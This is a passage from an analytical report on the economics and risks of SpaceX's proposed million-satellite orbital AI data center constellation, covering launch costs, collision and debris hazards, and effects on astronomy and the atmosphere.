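Thummala and Falco include costs in their scoring method but do not calculate a break-even launch price. In one hypothetical example, training costs $10 per unit in orbit and $12 on Google's chips on the ground, yet the ground still scores higher because it is faster and more reliable. Because the prices are hypothetical, they are not evidence that orbit is cheaper.

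The same paper repeats a trade-press estimate that a ton of solar arrays would supply 500 kilowatts and cost $5,000 per kilowatt to launch. That implies 500 watts per kilogram, three times the best figure Turyshev gives for spacecraft arrays. The estimate also does not include the rest of the satellite.

### How cheap launches could become

The heavier satellites break even only if launches cost roughly $100 per kilogram or less, about a fifteenth of the current cost. Forethought estimates that a Starship costs $90 million to build and about $5 million per flight to operate, so the cost per kilogram depends mostly on how many times SpaceX can reuse it.

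| Use of the rocket | Cost per flight | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages fly once | $95 million | $475 |
| Booster flies 10 times, ship once | $41 million | $228 |
| Both stages fly 10 times | $14 million | $93 |
| Both stages fly 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 |
| Both stages fly 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 |

SpaceX has not yet reflown a Starship upper stage. The table is also based on payloads of 150 to 200 tons, while the last two flights each carried about 52 tons. At that payload, a rocket that flew 10 times would still cost about $270 per kilogram.

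These are SpaceX's own costs, and customers pay more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that Starship could cost SpaceX less than $60 per kilogram if each part flew 10 times. If SpaceX kept 75 percent of the price as its margin, which is the highest estimate they cite, customers would pay nearly $250 per kilogram. At that margin, SpaceX could launch its own AI satellites for a quarter of what Google would pay. Computing in orbit might become profitable for SpaceX years before it does for companies that have to buy launches.

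Agüera y Arcas and colleagues base their date for $200 launches on a learning curve. They find that SpaceX's lowest price per kilogram has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total mass it has launched doubled. They start from Falcon Heavy, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched in total. A fall to $200 takes almost 10 doublings:

log(200 ÷ 1,800) ÷ log(0.8) ≈ 9.8

That means about 370,000 tons, or 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each. Spread over ten years, this is 180 flights a year, which would bring the price down to $200 by about 2035. With 72 percent less mass, the price would fall only to about $300.

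The date is very sensitive to the learning rate. Reasonable choices of data give rates from 18 percent, which requires about 860,000 tons, to 24 percent, which requires about 100,000. Prices have also not followed the curve recently. SpaceX launched more than 3,000 tons between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, which should have brought the price below $900 per kilogram. SpaceX's costs may have fallen further than its prices, since it has few competitors. The 2035 date depends on Starship being much cheaper than Falcon, and past Falcon prices cannot show whether it will be.

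### Google's "100 times" and other forecasts

In early November 2026, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, said that a data center in orbit might be up to 100 times more expensive than one on the ground. She was speaking at a Napa Valley conference held by The Information, which first reported the remark in *Google Energy Chief*. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said. According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, she also argued that the United States has enough power and that the real obstacles are permits and studies of new grid connections.

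The number is hard to believe for a complete data center. A hundred times Epoch's $44,000 is $4.4 million per kilowatt. Even with the heaviest satellite Turyshev considers and Falcon 9's list price, chips and launch together cost less than $230,000 per kilowatt. Mass-producing the satellites would add to that, but surely not millions of dollars per kilowatt.

Corio's figure is more plausible for power alone, which is her field. At a launch price of $3,600 per kilogram, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the cost of launched power at $14,700 per kilowatt per year for a Starlink V2 Mini and $135,800 for a satellite in OneWeb, another internet network. These costs are about 5 to 240 times what US data centers pay for power. Corio's figure would also be plausible for a small experimental satellite such as Google's own. It is unclear from her reported remarks which comparison she had in mind.

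Investors took the number literally. The short seller Jim Chanos read it as $5 trillion per gigawatt, TechRadar reported. The investment site TIKR combined it with SpaceX's statement that new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year. If the equipment cost 100 times as much and earned the same rent, it could take a century to pay for itself. At 10 times the cost, it could still take a decade, twice a satellite's expected life.

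Other people at Google are more optimistic about the long run. Travis Beals told NPR on launch day that he did not expect orbit to become cheaper than the ground within five years, but his team thinks it could become economical by 2035, according to Semafor. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects that in a decade or so people will see orbit as "a more normal way to build data centers", Fortune reported. These forecasts are consistent with Corio's comments, which were about costs today and what companies should try first.

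Jeff Bezos, whose rocket company Blue Origin competes with SpaceX, gave a longer timeline. In October 2025 he predicted that data centers in orbit would cost less than those on the ground within the next couple of decades, because night and weather don't interrupt solar power there. Blue Origin has a reason to promote the idea but is poorly placed to act on it soon. Forethought notes that Blue Origin shelved its work on a reusable upper stage, and that without one its launches could not get nearly as cheap as Starship's.

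Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions, according to TechRadar. The arithmetic supports him at current launch prices, although OpenAI competes with Musk and is building its own large data centers on the ground.

Researchers outside the rocket and AI companies mostly say the outcome depends on launches. An expert told Scientific American that even with reusable rockets, competing with data centers on the ground would take "a very large number of launches". In November, Tomaswick reported on a new paper by Turyshev, who accuses companies of basing business plans on rough calculations (Tomaswick, 2026, *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*). Turyshev has since written about launch, replacement costs and nuclear power for such satellites (Tomaswick, 2026, *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*).

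In May, Forethought expected computing in orbit to cost the same as computing on the ground within three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, if Starship stayed on schedule. That is slightly later than Musk predicts and earlier than Google does. Forethought thinks much of the new computing capacity built in the 2030s, perhaps most of it, could be in orbit.

Musk argues that satellites get free power and have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs", as he put it in February 2026 when he announced SpaceX's merger with xAI. They need no technicians, but replacing them every five years is an ongoing cost.

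### Paying more for speed

Orbit could also be worth a higher price if it let companies use their chips sooner. If new computing equipment earns back its cost within a year, a kilowatt of chips earns at least $30,000 a year. In Forethought's scenario with launches at $250 per kilogram, a data center in orbit costs $10,600 more per kilowatt than one on the ground with a grid connection. A company whose chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of power could earn that back in about four months.

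The argument works even at today's launch prices. In the comparison above, with launch at $1,500 per kilogram, orbit costs $28,900 more per kilowatt than the ground, slightly less than a year's income. A company facing a two-year wait for power could afford that if it could get a satellite and a launch right away. Forethought writes that space may soon be the fastest place to build, whether or not it is cheaper, because satellite operators deal with a few federal agencies, while each ground site needs its own local approvals.

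But companies can also avoid waiting for the grid by generating their own power on the ground. Forethought estimates that a data center with its own solar panels and gas turbines costs slightly less than one on the grid. If gas turbines are unavailable, it estimates that solar panels and batteries cost $4,900 more per kilowatt than a grid connection, which is less than half the extra cost of orbit if launches cost $250 per kilogram. Musk's AI company got its first Memphis data center running in 122 days, far sooner than anyone could now put the same computing in orbit.

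High rents may not last, either. They reflect a shortage of computing and would probably fall if companies added capacity, in orbit or on the ground, as fast as Musk predicts. An operator that launched satellites at today's prices would still have to recover the cost over the following years while competing with cheaper data centers on the ground. Faster deployment also has no value if chips are the bottleneck, and SpaceX expects to have more power than chips in 2027.

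## Whether a million satellites would crowd orbit

Musk says space is too big for satellites to crowd it, and he has a good case by volume alone. The region between 500 and 1,000 kilometers up holds about 320 billion cubic kilometers. A million satellites spread evenly through it would be nearly 70 kilometers apart, about a thousand times AI1's span. Extending the region to 2,000 kilometers more than triples its volume.

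But satellites at these altitudes travel about 7.5 kilometers a second and circle Earth more than 14 times a day, so each one sweeps through a large volume of space.

### Collisions without steering

The formula for how often gas molecules collide also works for satellites on random paths. Thiele and three colleagues use it in Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*:

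collisions per satellite = density × cross-section × relative speed

A million satellites in 320 billion cubic kilometers give a density of 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per cubic kilometer. For orbits pointing in random directions, the relative speed averages four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 kilometers a second. The cross-section is the area around one satellite's center that another's center must cross for the two to touch. A value of 0.005 square kilometers counts every pass within 40 meters as a collision. The rate for each satellite is then:

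(3.1 × 10⁻⁶) × 0.005 × 10 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per second

That is about five collisions a year for each satellite. Since each collision involves two satellites, the whole constellation would have 2.5 million a year, or one every 13 seconds.

The 40-meter distance is a cautious choice. Thiele and colleagues note that two thin rods at random angles typically touch when their centers pass within 0.3 times their length, which would be 21 meters for AI1. Using that distance lowers the rate to about 1.4 collisions per satellite per year, which is still far too many.

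No operator would let its satellites fly at random, so this is not a forecast. To have only one collision in ten years, SpaceX would have to use orderly orbits and steering to prevent all but one of about 25 million.

Starlink's record shows that maneuvering satellites to avoid collisions works at today's scale. Thiele and colleagues estimate that without maneuvers, Starlink satellites would have had a possible collision with a cataloged object about every six days in June 2025, a rate of roughly 60 a year. No major collision has occurred. But avoiding a few hundred possible collisions is little evidence that SpaceX could avoid 25 million.

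### Where the satellites would fly

SpaceX does not plan to spread its satellites evenly. In its March filing to the FCC, it gave this example of how it might arrange them, in which each ring is a single orbit that many satellites share.

| Altitude | Tilt from the equator | Rings | Satellites per ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 686–718 km | About 30° | 750 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | 97–98° | 22 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
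| 946–978 km | About 30° | 750 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | 99° | 22 | 11,539 | 253,858 |

Only the half of the satellites in near-polar rings could follow the line between day and night. The rest would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit.

Satellites in the near-polar rings would be about 4 kilometers apart instead of 70. This is safer than it sounds because neighbors in a ring move at the same speed in the same direction. Even satellites in the next ring up, less than 2 kilometers away, would drift past at a few meters per second. By the formula above, cutting relative speed from 10 kilometers per second to a few meters per second reduces the collision rate more than a thousandfold.

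Crossing a ring is much more dangerous. A satellite crossing one at the same altitude would have about half a second to pass between two of the ring's satellites. The altitude ranges in the table also overlap by 11 kilometers, so some near-polar satellites would have to cross the 30-degree group unless SpaceX staggers the rings.

The 30-degree rings would cross one another too. Each altitude would have 30 of them, so a satellite would cross the other 29 twice per lap, or about 850 times a day. The satellites in each ring would be 133 kilometers apart, so one would pass any given point on the ring about every 18 seconds. With good timing, every satellite would pass through the gaps in the other rings, as cars can cross an intersection without stopping if they all keep to a schedule. A satellite that can no longer control its orbit would gradually drift off schedule.

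SpaceX told the FCC that the constellation would occupy only 0.005 percent of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It calculated this by drawing a tube 1 kilometer wide around each ring. The arithmetic is right, but the tubes lie in two altitude bands that together make up about 7 percent of the volume. Within those bands, the average density would be more than 60 times what Thiele and colleagues found in Starlink's main shell. Another operator could use the space between the tubes only by fitting its own satellites into SpaceX's schedule.

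### Competition for the dawn-dusk orbit

Satellites in most orbits can spread out around the globe, but those that need constant sunlight all have to fly close to the line between day and night. They can vary their altitude but have little choice about the direction of the orbit. Shi and Christensen (2026) found in *To ODC or not to ODC*, written for the Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable, that many of SpaceX's competitors want the same orbit.

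| Operator | Planned satellites | Planned orbits |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 | 500–2,000 km, 30-degree and sun-synchronous |
| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous |
| Cowboy Space | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | 2,800 | 500–1,000 km, low-inclination and dawn-dusk |
| Google and Planet | 81 | About 650 km, dawn-dusk |
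| Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology | 16 | 700–800 km, dawn-dusk |

SpaceX's competitors alone plan more than 160,000 satellites, about ten times as many as all the working satellites in orbit today. Most of these plans may never go ahead, and Starcloud, one of the competitors, had launched only one satellite by May.

Dawn-dusk satellites can also travel in opposite directions, because they can cross the equator northbound at either 6 a.m. or 6 p.m. local time, as Smith (2026) explains in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would meet near the equator almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers a second. Operators could avoid this by agreeing on one direction.

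Near the poles, the problem is other kinds of satellites. Many imaging satellites use sun-synchronous orbits that cross the equator in mid-morning, when the light is good for photographs. Near-polar orbits are far apart at the equator but converge at high latitudes, like lines of longitude. A dawn-dusk satellite therefore crosses the mid-morning paths near both poles on every orbit, at relative speeds of roughly 8 to 12 kilometers a second. The *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) points out that satellites also bunch up at the highest latitude they reach, where they turn back toward the equator.

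Boucher (2026) reports in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* that the first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian satellites. Canada's three RADARSAT Constellation satellites, which monitor sea ice and ships with radar, use a dawn-dusk orbit about 600 kilometers up, close to the altitude SpaceX gives for AI1. Starmind satellites flying below the Canadian ones would not routinely cross their paths, and any that failed there would sink away from them. But Canadian satellites would have to descend through Starmind's shell at the end of their lives, and any Starmind satellites at 700 or 1,000 kilometers would have to descend past the Canadian ones.

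### How often satellites already dodge

About 16,000 working satellites are in orbit, up from around 10,000 in 2024, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). More than 11,000 of them are Starlinks.

Starlink satellites avoid collisions automatically. SpaceX predicts close approaches by comparing the satellites' expected paths with those of other objects. A satellite usually needs only a small adjustment that keeps it in its normal orbit. In rare cases, when a close approach is imminent, it may have to raise or lower its orbit quickly, which takes more fuel, according to *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024).

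In its latest semiannual report to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026, or one every 76 seconds. That was 39 percent more than in the previous six months. Part of the long-term increase comes from greater caution. Starlink satellites now move when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000.

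Three of the ten objects that Starlinks dodged most often were satellites operated with China's Zhejiang Lab. Those three crossed a busy orbital shell and caused 4,240 maneuvers in six months.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, worries about the small risk left after each maneuver. He told Pultarova that a maneuver reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million, which is negligible until the satellites have made a million maneuvers. His figure seems too high for Starlink, since SpaceX already maneuvers its satellites at less than a third of that risk. But his reasoning matters more as the number of satellites grows.

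At Starlink's current rate of about 40 maneuvers per satellite per year, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year. The risk left after each maneuver would have to average less than 1 in 400 million to cause fewer than one expected collision in ten years. Starmind might need fewer maneuvers per satellite if it flew in emptier shells, or many more if its competitors also launched. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, notes that doubling the satellites in a shell roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet.

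Avoidance also depends on knowing where the other object is. SpaceX reported 22 cases in six months in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as much as intended:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites that nobody had properly screened yet | 5 |
| Outage of the US government's tracking website | 3 |
| Poor or missing data from the other satellite's operator | 2 |

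Twenty-two failures in more than 200,000 maneuvers is a very good record, and none led to a collision. At the same rate, though, a million satellites would have more than 4,000 such failures a year. SpaceX could not fix most of the causes by improving its own satellites.

SpaceX considers unshared flight paths the main collision hazard, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Identifies Unshared Ephemeris Data as Primary Orbital Collision Hazard* (2026). According to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), Starlinks encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths. In six months, Starlinks had about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. These figures support SpaceX's call for better data but weaken Musk's claim that crowding is no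 concern, because his company cannot make Chinese or Russian operators share their plans.

### If operators lost control

Thiele and colleagues developed the CRASH Clock to measure how much safety depends on steering. It estimates the average time until a possible collision between cataloged objects if all satellites suddenly stopped maneuvering. Here are its values for three dates, with the chance of at least one possible collision in the first day:

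| Date | CRASH Clock | Chance in the first 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | Less than 1% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

The chance after a time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is the clock's value.

The clock counts any pass within 10 meters between two satellites as a possible collision, and many of those would be near misses. If the distance is based on average satellite size instead, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 days to 23. But the clock ignores debris too small to track, and the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page gives this as a reason to consider it conservative. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* said the exact number matters less than the trend.

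With the same 10-meter distance, a million satellites spread evenly between 500 and 1,000 kilometers would reduce the clock to about three and a half minutes. This assumes random orbits, but Starmind's rings would take time to become random. A satellite in a 30-degree ring would take about five days to drift halfway to its neighbor if its altitude were off by 100 meters, so SpaceX would probably have days to restore control before the pattern broke down. However, Thiele and colleagues simulated the actual orbits of today's satellites and got close-approach rates within a factor of two of the random estimate, so existing constellations seem to gain little protection from their order.

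A solar storm is the most likely cause of a widespread loss of control. It heats and expands the upper atmosphere, which slows satellites unpredictably. During a storm in May 2024, nearly half of working satellites in low Earth orbit maneuvered within three days, which made collisions very hard to predict. Position errors in such a storm can reach several kilometers, about the distance between neighbors in Starmind's near-polar rings. Drag is much weaker at 700 or 1,000 kilometers than at Starlink's altitude, so errors there should be smaller. But a storm can also damage electronics, and the 1859 storm was at least twice as intense as the one in 2024.

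Software can fail too. In 2019 a European science satellite had to move to avoid a Starlink satellite because a bug in SpaceX's alert system had kept the company's operators from seeing that the risk of a collision was rising. A bug in software shared by a million satellites could affect all of them at once.

### Dead satellites and small debris

A dead satellite cannot maneuver, so every working satellite in its path must move out of the way. Even if a million satellites were spread evenly, a dead one would pass within a kilometer of another about eight times a day.

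Operators usually describe safety per satellite, and Shi and Christensen warn that rules written this way don't suit constellations of this size. With a million satellites, a 99 percent disposal success rate would leave 10,000 dead ones in orbit each time SpaceX replaced the fleet. A 1-in-1,000 collision risk for each satellite would mean an expected 1,000 collisions across the fleet. Shi and Christensen recommend that regulators judge the total risk and approve such constellations in phases, though they also caution against assuming the worst.

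Satellites also can't avoid debris that is too small to track. Low Earth orbit contains more than a million pieces between 1 and 10 centimeters across, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026). At 10 kilometers a second, a 10-gram piece has about as much kinetic energy as a small car at highway speed.

If those pieces were spread evenly between 500 and 2,000 kilometers, one would hit each AI1 about every ten years, and a million satellites would take about 100,000 hits a year. The real rate could easily be ten times lower, because the debris is spread unevenly and some of it orbits higher. Most hits would go through a solar panel and do limited damage. A hit on the computer, batteries or thrusters could leave the satellite dead or break it apart.

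Marcy concludes that collisions are inevitable and that large data centers in orbit would make a chain reaction more likely. But Marcy assumes structures 4 kilometers wide, each producing 5 gigawatts, which would be very hard to steer around debris. AI1 is small enough to avoid tracked objects.

However, smaller satellites do not reduce the number of debris hits. Supplying 5 gigawatts would take about 42,000 AI1s, and their panels would cover about 25 square kilometers, somewhat more than Marcy's single structure. Splitting the computing among many satellites limits the damage from each hit, but the operator then has to keep the satellites from colliding with one another.

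### When collisions become a chain reaction

Kessler syndrome begins when collisions create debris faster than the thin air removes it. Each breakup must lead, on average, to more than one further breakup:

fragments per breakup × chance that a fragment causes another breakup before it falls > 1

Suppose a collision produces 1,000 large fragments that stay up for ten years among a million evenly spread satellites. If each satellite has a central body of 10 square meters, and hits on its panels don't break it apart, each fragment has about a 1 percent chance of hitting a body each year, or about 10 percent over ten years. With no steering, one collision would lead to about 100 more. If the satellites dodged 99 percent of the fragments, it would lead to about one more, which is the threshold for a chain reaction.

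These inputs are rough, but they show why altitude and control matter. Fragments that fall out of orbit within a year have much less time to hit anything. If satellites can no longer dodge, a constellation safely below the threshold could end up far above it.

Earlier studies cited by Thiele and colleagues found that Starlink's main shell at 550 kilometers and orbits above 600 to 800 kilometers are already past the threshold for long-term runaway growth in debris. The chain reaction would take decades to centuries to develop, so those orbits are not about to become unusable. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to a large oil spill, after which operators could keep working but at greater risk.

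Two of the worst debris events, a Chinese anti-satellite test in 2007 and a collision between two satellites in 2009, left a peak in debris around 800 kilometers. SpaceX's example layout puts its satellites below and above that peak. This is sensible, although the debris will slowly sink through the lower group. It sinks faster when the Sun is active, because the atmosphere expands. In the 200-year simulations of *Simulating the Evolution of Lethal Non-Trackable Population* (2024), the amount of debris at lower altitudes differed by orders of magnitude between periods of high and low solar activity.

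### SpaceX's reply

In its March filing, SpaceX accused Amazon and the satellite company Viasat of "fearmongering" about congestion. Both compete with SpaceX, so they have a motive to exaggerate. NASA, which has no such motive, raised concerns about debris and asked for more detail about the orbits and deployment schedule.

SpaceX relies mainly on its record. It had more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience and only one inactive satellite in orbit. It publishes its satellites' predicted positions, with their uncertainties, about once an hour. It also retires many working satellites that it expects to become unreliable. No other operator has managed nearly as many satellites, and even critics such as Lewis say SpaceX is doing an excellent job.

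The July report lists four Starlinks that failed between late March and mid-June and could no longer maneuver. Four failures among more than 10,000 satellites in about seven months is far better than a 99 percent disposal rate would imply. At the same rate, a million satellites would have roughly 650 failures a year.

Starlink's low altitude, about 480 to 550 kilometers, also helps because air drag soon brings down dead satellites. SpaceX expected one of the four to fall from 462 kilometers in about ten months, and another reentered within weeks. A dead AI1 could stay up for a decade or more at 700 kilometers and probably for centuries at 1,000, so dead satellites would accumulate. SpaceX told the FCC that it is working on ways to reduce the risk from satellites that can only drift down, but it has not yet chosen the final design and altitudes or completed the detailed collision analysis.

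SpaceX also plans to release new satellites at low altitude and check them before they climb. This removes many faulty satellites early, but it creates traffic. A Starlink satellite takes 15 to 17 days to reach its working altitude. If Starmind's 550 daily replacements climbed at the same pace, almost 9,000 satellites would be climbing at any time, passing the orbits of the International Space Station and Starlink. A similar number might be coming down.

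SpaceX says that it claims no exclusive rights to its orbits and that its narrow bands leave room for several competing systems of similar size. Other altitudes do have enough volume for them. Lewis, however, told Pultarova that the only safe way to run several large constellations is to keep their orbits from intersecting, which means the first operator to occupy an altitude shuts everyone else out of it, even if the shell is still almost entirely empty.

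## Effects on the night sky and the atmosphere

Even if a million satellites never collided, they would reflect sunlight toward the ground, and each would burn up in the atmosphere at the end of its life. Astronomers have studied the reflected light in some detail, but the effects on the atmosphere are much less certain.

### Why the satellites would be visible

People can see a satellite when it is in sunlight and they are in the dark. For most low satellites, this happens only in the hour or two after sunset and before sunrise. Dawn-dusk satellites fly above the line between day and night, so Earth's rotation carries every observer beneath them twice a day, at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m.

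After that, the satellites sink toward the horizon. By the geometry Marcy uses, an observer at the equator loses sight of a ring 600 kilometers up after about 1.6 hours and one 1,000 kilometers up after two hours. In summer, much of this happens in daylight. In winter, middle latitudes are already getting dark by 6 p.m., and in *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) expect the rings to sweep through otherwise dark skies. In the far north and south, part of a ring would stay above the horizon throughout the winter night.

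The half of Starmind in 30-degree orbits would behave more like today's satellites. These satellites would be most noticeable in the tropics and subtropics. Seen from a latitude of 50 degrees, they would never rise more than about 10 degrees above the horizon.

### The brightness limit

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Smaller numbers are brighter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100. The International Astronomical Union asks operators to keep satellites fainter than magnitude 7, just too faint for the naked eye. Above 550 kilometers the limit is stricter:

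limit = 7 + 2.5 × log₁₀(altitude in km ÷ 550)

At 1,000 kilometers this gives about 7.6. Higher satellites cross a telescope's image more slowly, so they leave more light on each part of the detector.

SpaceX told the FCC that it aims for a brightness of magnitude 7 and is testing ways to shade and tilt the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar arrays. The goal is voluntary because the FCC considers effects on astronomy outside its jurisdiction.

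SpaceX has already dimmed its Starlink satellites with mirror-like films, black paint and tilted solar arrays. The average magnitudes below come from *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (2025).

| Satellite | Altitude | Average magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink VisorSat, an earlier model | 550 km | 6.4 |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 550 km | 6.4 |
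| Starlink V2 Mini | 450 km | 6.0 |
| Starlink V2 Mini for direct links to phones | 350 km | 5.2 |
| OneWeb | 1,200 km | 7.9 |

The V2 Mini is more than four times as large as earlier Starlinks but no brighter at the same altitude, so the dimming worked. But no Starlink model meets the limit on average, and the newer low-flying models are even brighter. Mallama also found in *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites* (2026) that VisorSats brightened by 0.6 magnitudes between 2021 and 2026, so a satellite that meets the limit at launch may later exceed it.

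Rayworth, Vida and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic non-compliance of satellite megaconstellations with IAU brightness limits*, recorded about 25,000 satellite tracks over Ontario in late 2024. Starlink satellites exceeded the IAU brightness limit on about a quarter of the passes the cameras could have caught, and OneWeb satellites on about 6 percent. *Simulated impact on LSST data of Starlink V1.5 and V2 satellites* (2025) had predicted that fewer than one in a thousand V2 satellites would appear brighter than magnitude 7 to one large telescope in the first hour of a summer night. The average V2 Mini turned out to be brighter than magnitude 7, though under different conditions.

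AI1 would be harder to dim than a V2 Mini because its solar array, at about 600 square meters, is nearly six times as large. If AI1 reflected light in the same way, it would average about magnitude 4.7 at 600 kilometers, and SpaceX would have to remove almost 90 percent of the remaining reflected light to meet the limit.

### How many satellites people would see

Marcy's March 2026 study describes the most dramatic case, in which dozens of structures 4 kilometers across would look almost as wide as the Moon and brighter than Venus. Its brightness figures do not apply to AI1 because they are for structures of that size.

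Boley and colleagues model SpaceX's constellation with a reflecting area of 800 square meters per satellite and no special dimming. In their model, 79,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 5 would be well above the horizon for an observer at a latitude of 30 degrees at 6 p.m. in midwinter, compared with about 470 stars. The model contains almost 1.2 million satellites because the orbits SpaceX listed in a May filing would hold more than the million satellites it requested.

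The brightness assumption matters much more than that extra fifth. The study's formula gives a satellite 700 kilometers overhead a magnitude of about 0, roughly 100 times brighter than a scaled-up V2 Mini. If every satellite were 100 times fainter than in the model, about 5,100 would still be brighter than magnitude 5, ten times the number of stars that bright. If SpaceX met its magnitude 7 target, people would see few or none.

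According to Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, if the satellites were a magnitude or two brighter than the target, about 2,000 would be visible to the naked eye well after sunset, when fewer are in sunlight.

### Lost observations

Telescopes detect satellites far fainter than magnitude 7, so meeting that limit would not solve the problem for astronomers. Hainaut, of the European Southern Observatory, calculates that a million satellites at the limit would spoil about 6 to 16 percent of the image area in five-minute exposures early in the night. The same observatory loses about 10 percent of its time to bad weather and about 3 percent to equipment failures. To keep losses from satellites below those from equipment failures, the world could have only about 100,000 satellites in total, even if all of them met the limit.

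The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is especially vulnerable because it photographs a very wide area of sky, and a bright trail can overload its detectors and create ghost trails elsewhere in the image. Hainaut expects a million satellites at magnitude 7 to spoil 1 to 3 percent of Rubin's image area. At magnitude 6, which is brighter, they would spoil 39 percent straight overhead and nearly all of the image area lower in the sky toward the Sun.

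Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of Rubin's observations in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, using the layout in SpaceX's March filing. On the worst nights, more than 80 percent of exposures would contain at least one sunlit satellite. The average over the year is about 20 percent, and 82 percent of exposures would lose no pixels.

The damage is concentrated in twilight, when Rubin makes about a quarter of its observations. A typical twilight exposure would contain about 100 streaks, and on an average night these exposures would lose 7 percent of their pixels. Twilight is also when astronomers search for asteroids close to the Sun's direction, including some that could threaten Earth. Rubin typically needs six separate observations to discover an asteroid, so modest losses in each image add up. Reducing the number of satellites tenfold,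 to 100,000, would reduce the average twilight loss about threefold, to 2.3 percent.

Jangid and colleagues assume satellites with 400 kilowatts of power and nearly three times AI1's panel area, so their brightness estimate for each satellite is too high for SpaceX's first design. It may fit later designs better, since Boley and colleagues report that SpaceX told the FCC in September it might use areas of up to 1,500 square meters.

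Estimates of background glow differ more. Jangid and colleagues find that the satellites could make a moonless twilight sky more than ten times brighter than its natural background. Hainaut finds an increase of about 10 percent at most, even for satellites two magnitudes brighter than the limit. The two studies cover different hours and assume different satellites, but their estimates of the increase differ about a hundredfold, so the size of this effect remains unsettled.

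### Infrared and radio noise

The satellites would still affect infrared and radio astronomy while in Earth's shadow. Each would radiate more than 100 kilowatts of heat, which infrared telescopes can detect day and night. SpaceX says there is no widely accepted limit on this radiation and that it will work on one with the US National Science Foundation.

Satellites also interfere with radio telescopes through their transmissions and stray emissions from their electronics. *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (2025) describes the largest survey yet of Starlink emissions in the range to be used by the low-frequency half of the Square Kilometre Array, a radio observatory under construction. International rules protect only 3.7 percent of that range for astronomy, and satellites sometimes emit in the protected part too. *SNIFFLES I* (2026) extended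 the search to 1–26 gigahertz and found significant effects on observations there. It also warns that astronomers will increasingly be unable to avoid pointing telescopes near satellites.

SpaceX replies that Starmind will communicate almost entirely by laser and use radio only as a backup. It also reports no harmful incidents under its agreement with US radio observatories. This addresses much of the concern about transmissions, but not the concern about stray noise from a million powerful computers. Boley and colleagues raise that risk without modeling it, and its severity will depend on how well SpaceX shields the electronics.

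### What burned-up satellites leave behind

When a satellite reenters, most of it vaporizes. Its aluminum combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of aluminum oxide, and the heat turns some of the surrounding air into nitrogen oxides. *Space Sustainability* (2026) explains that the particles can help chlorine destroy ozone and that nitrogen oxides can also damage the ozone layer. Other metals, such as copper and nickel, may speed up further reactions that scientists have barely studied in the cold, dry stratosphere. Satellites designed to burn up completely are safer for people on the ground but leave more material in the air.

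Ferreira and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a 250-kilogram satellite leaves about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide when it burns up, or 12 percent of its mass. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (Ohs, Stock and colleagues, 2025) uses a ratio of 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of satellite. The table applies both ratios to the 200,000 satellites that Starmind would have to replace each year.

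| Assumed mass of one satellite | Total mass reentering per year | Aluminum oxide per year | Nitrogen oxides per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 t (AI1, low reading) | 340,000 t | 41,000 t | 140,000 t |
| 2.1 t (AI1, high reading) | 430,000 t | 51,000 t | 170,000 t |
| 7.1 t (Turyshev, high estimate) | 1.4 million t | 170,000 t | 570,000 t |

Ferreira and colleagues estimated that all the satellites that reentered in 2022 produced about 17 tons of aluminum oxide. Starmind would produce at least 2,400 times as much. AI1 may contain proportionally less aluminum than the satellite they modeled, but even half as much aluminum oxide would be at least 1,200 times the 2022 amount.

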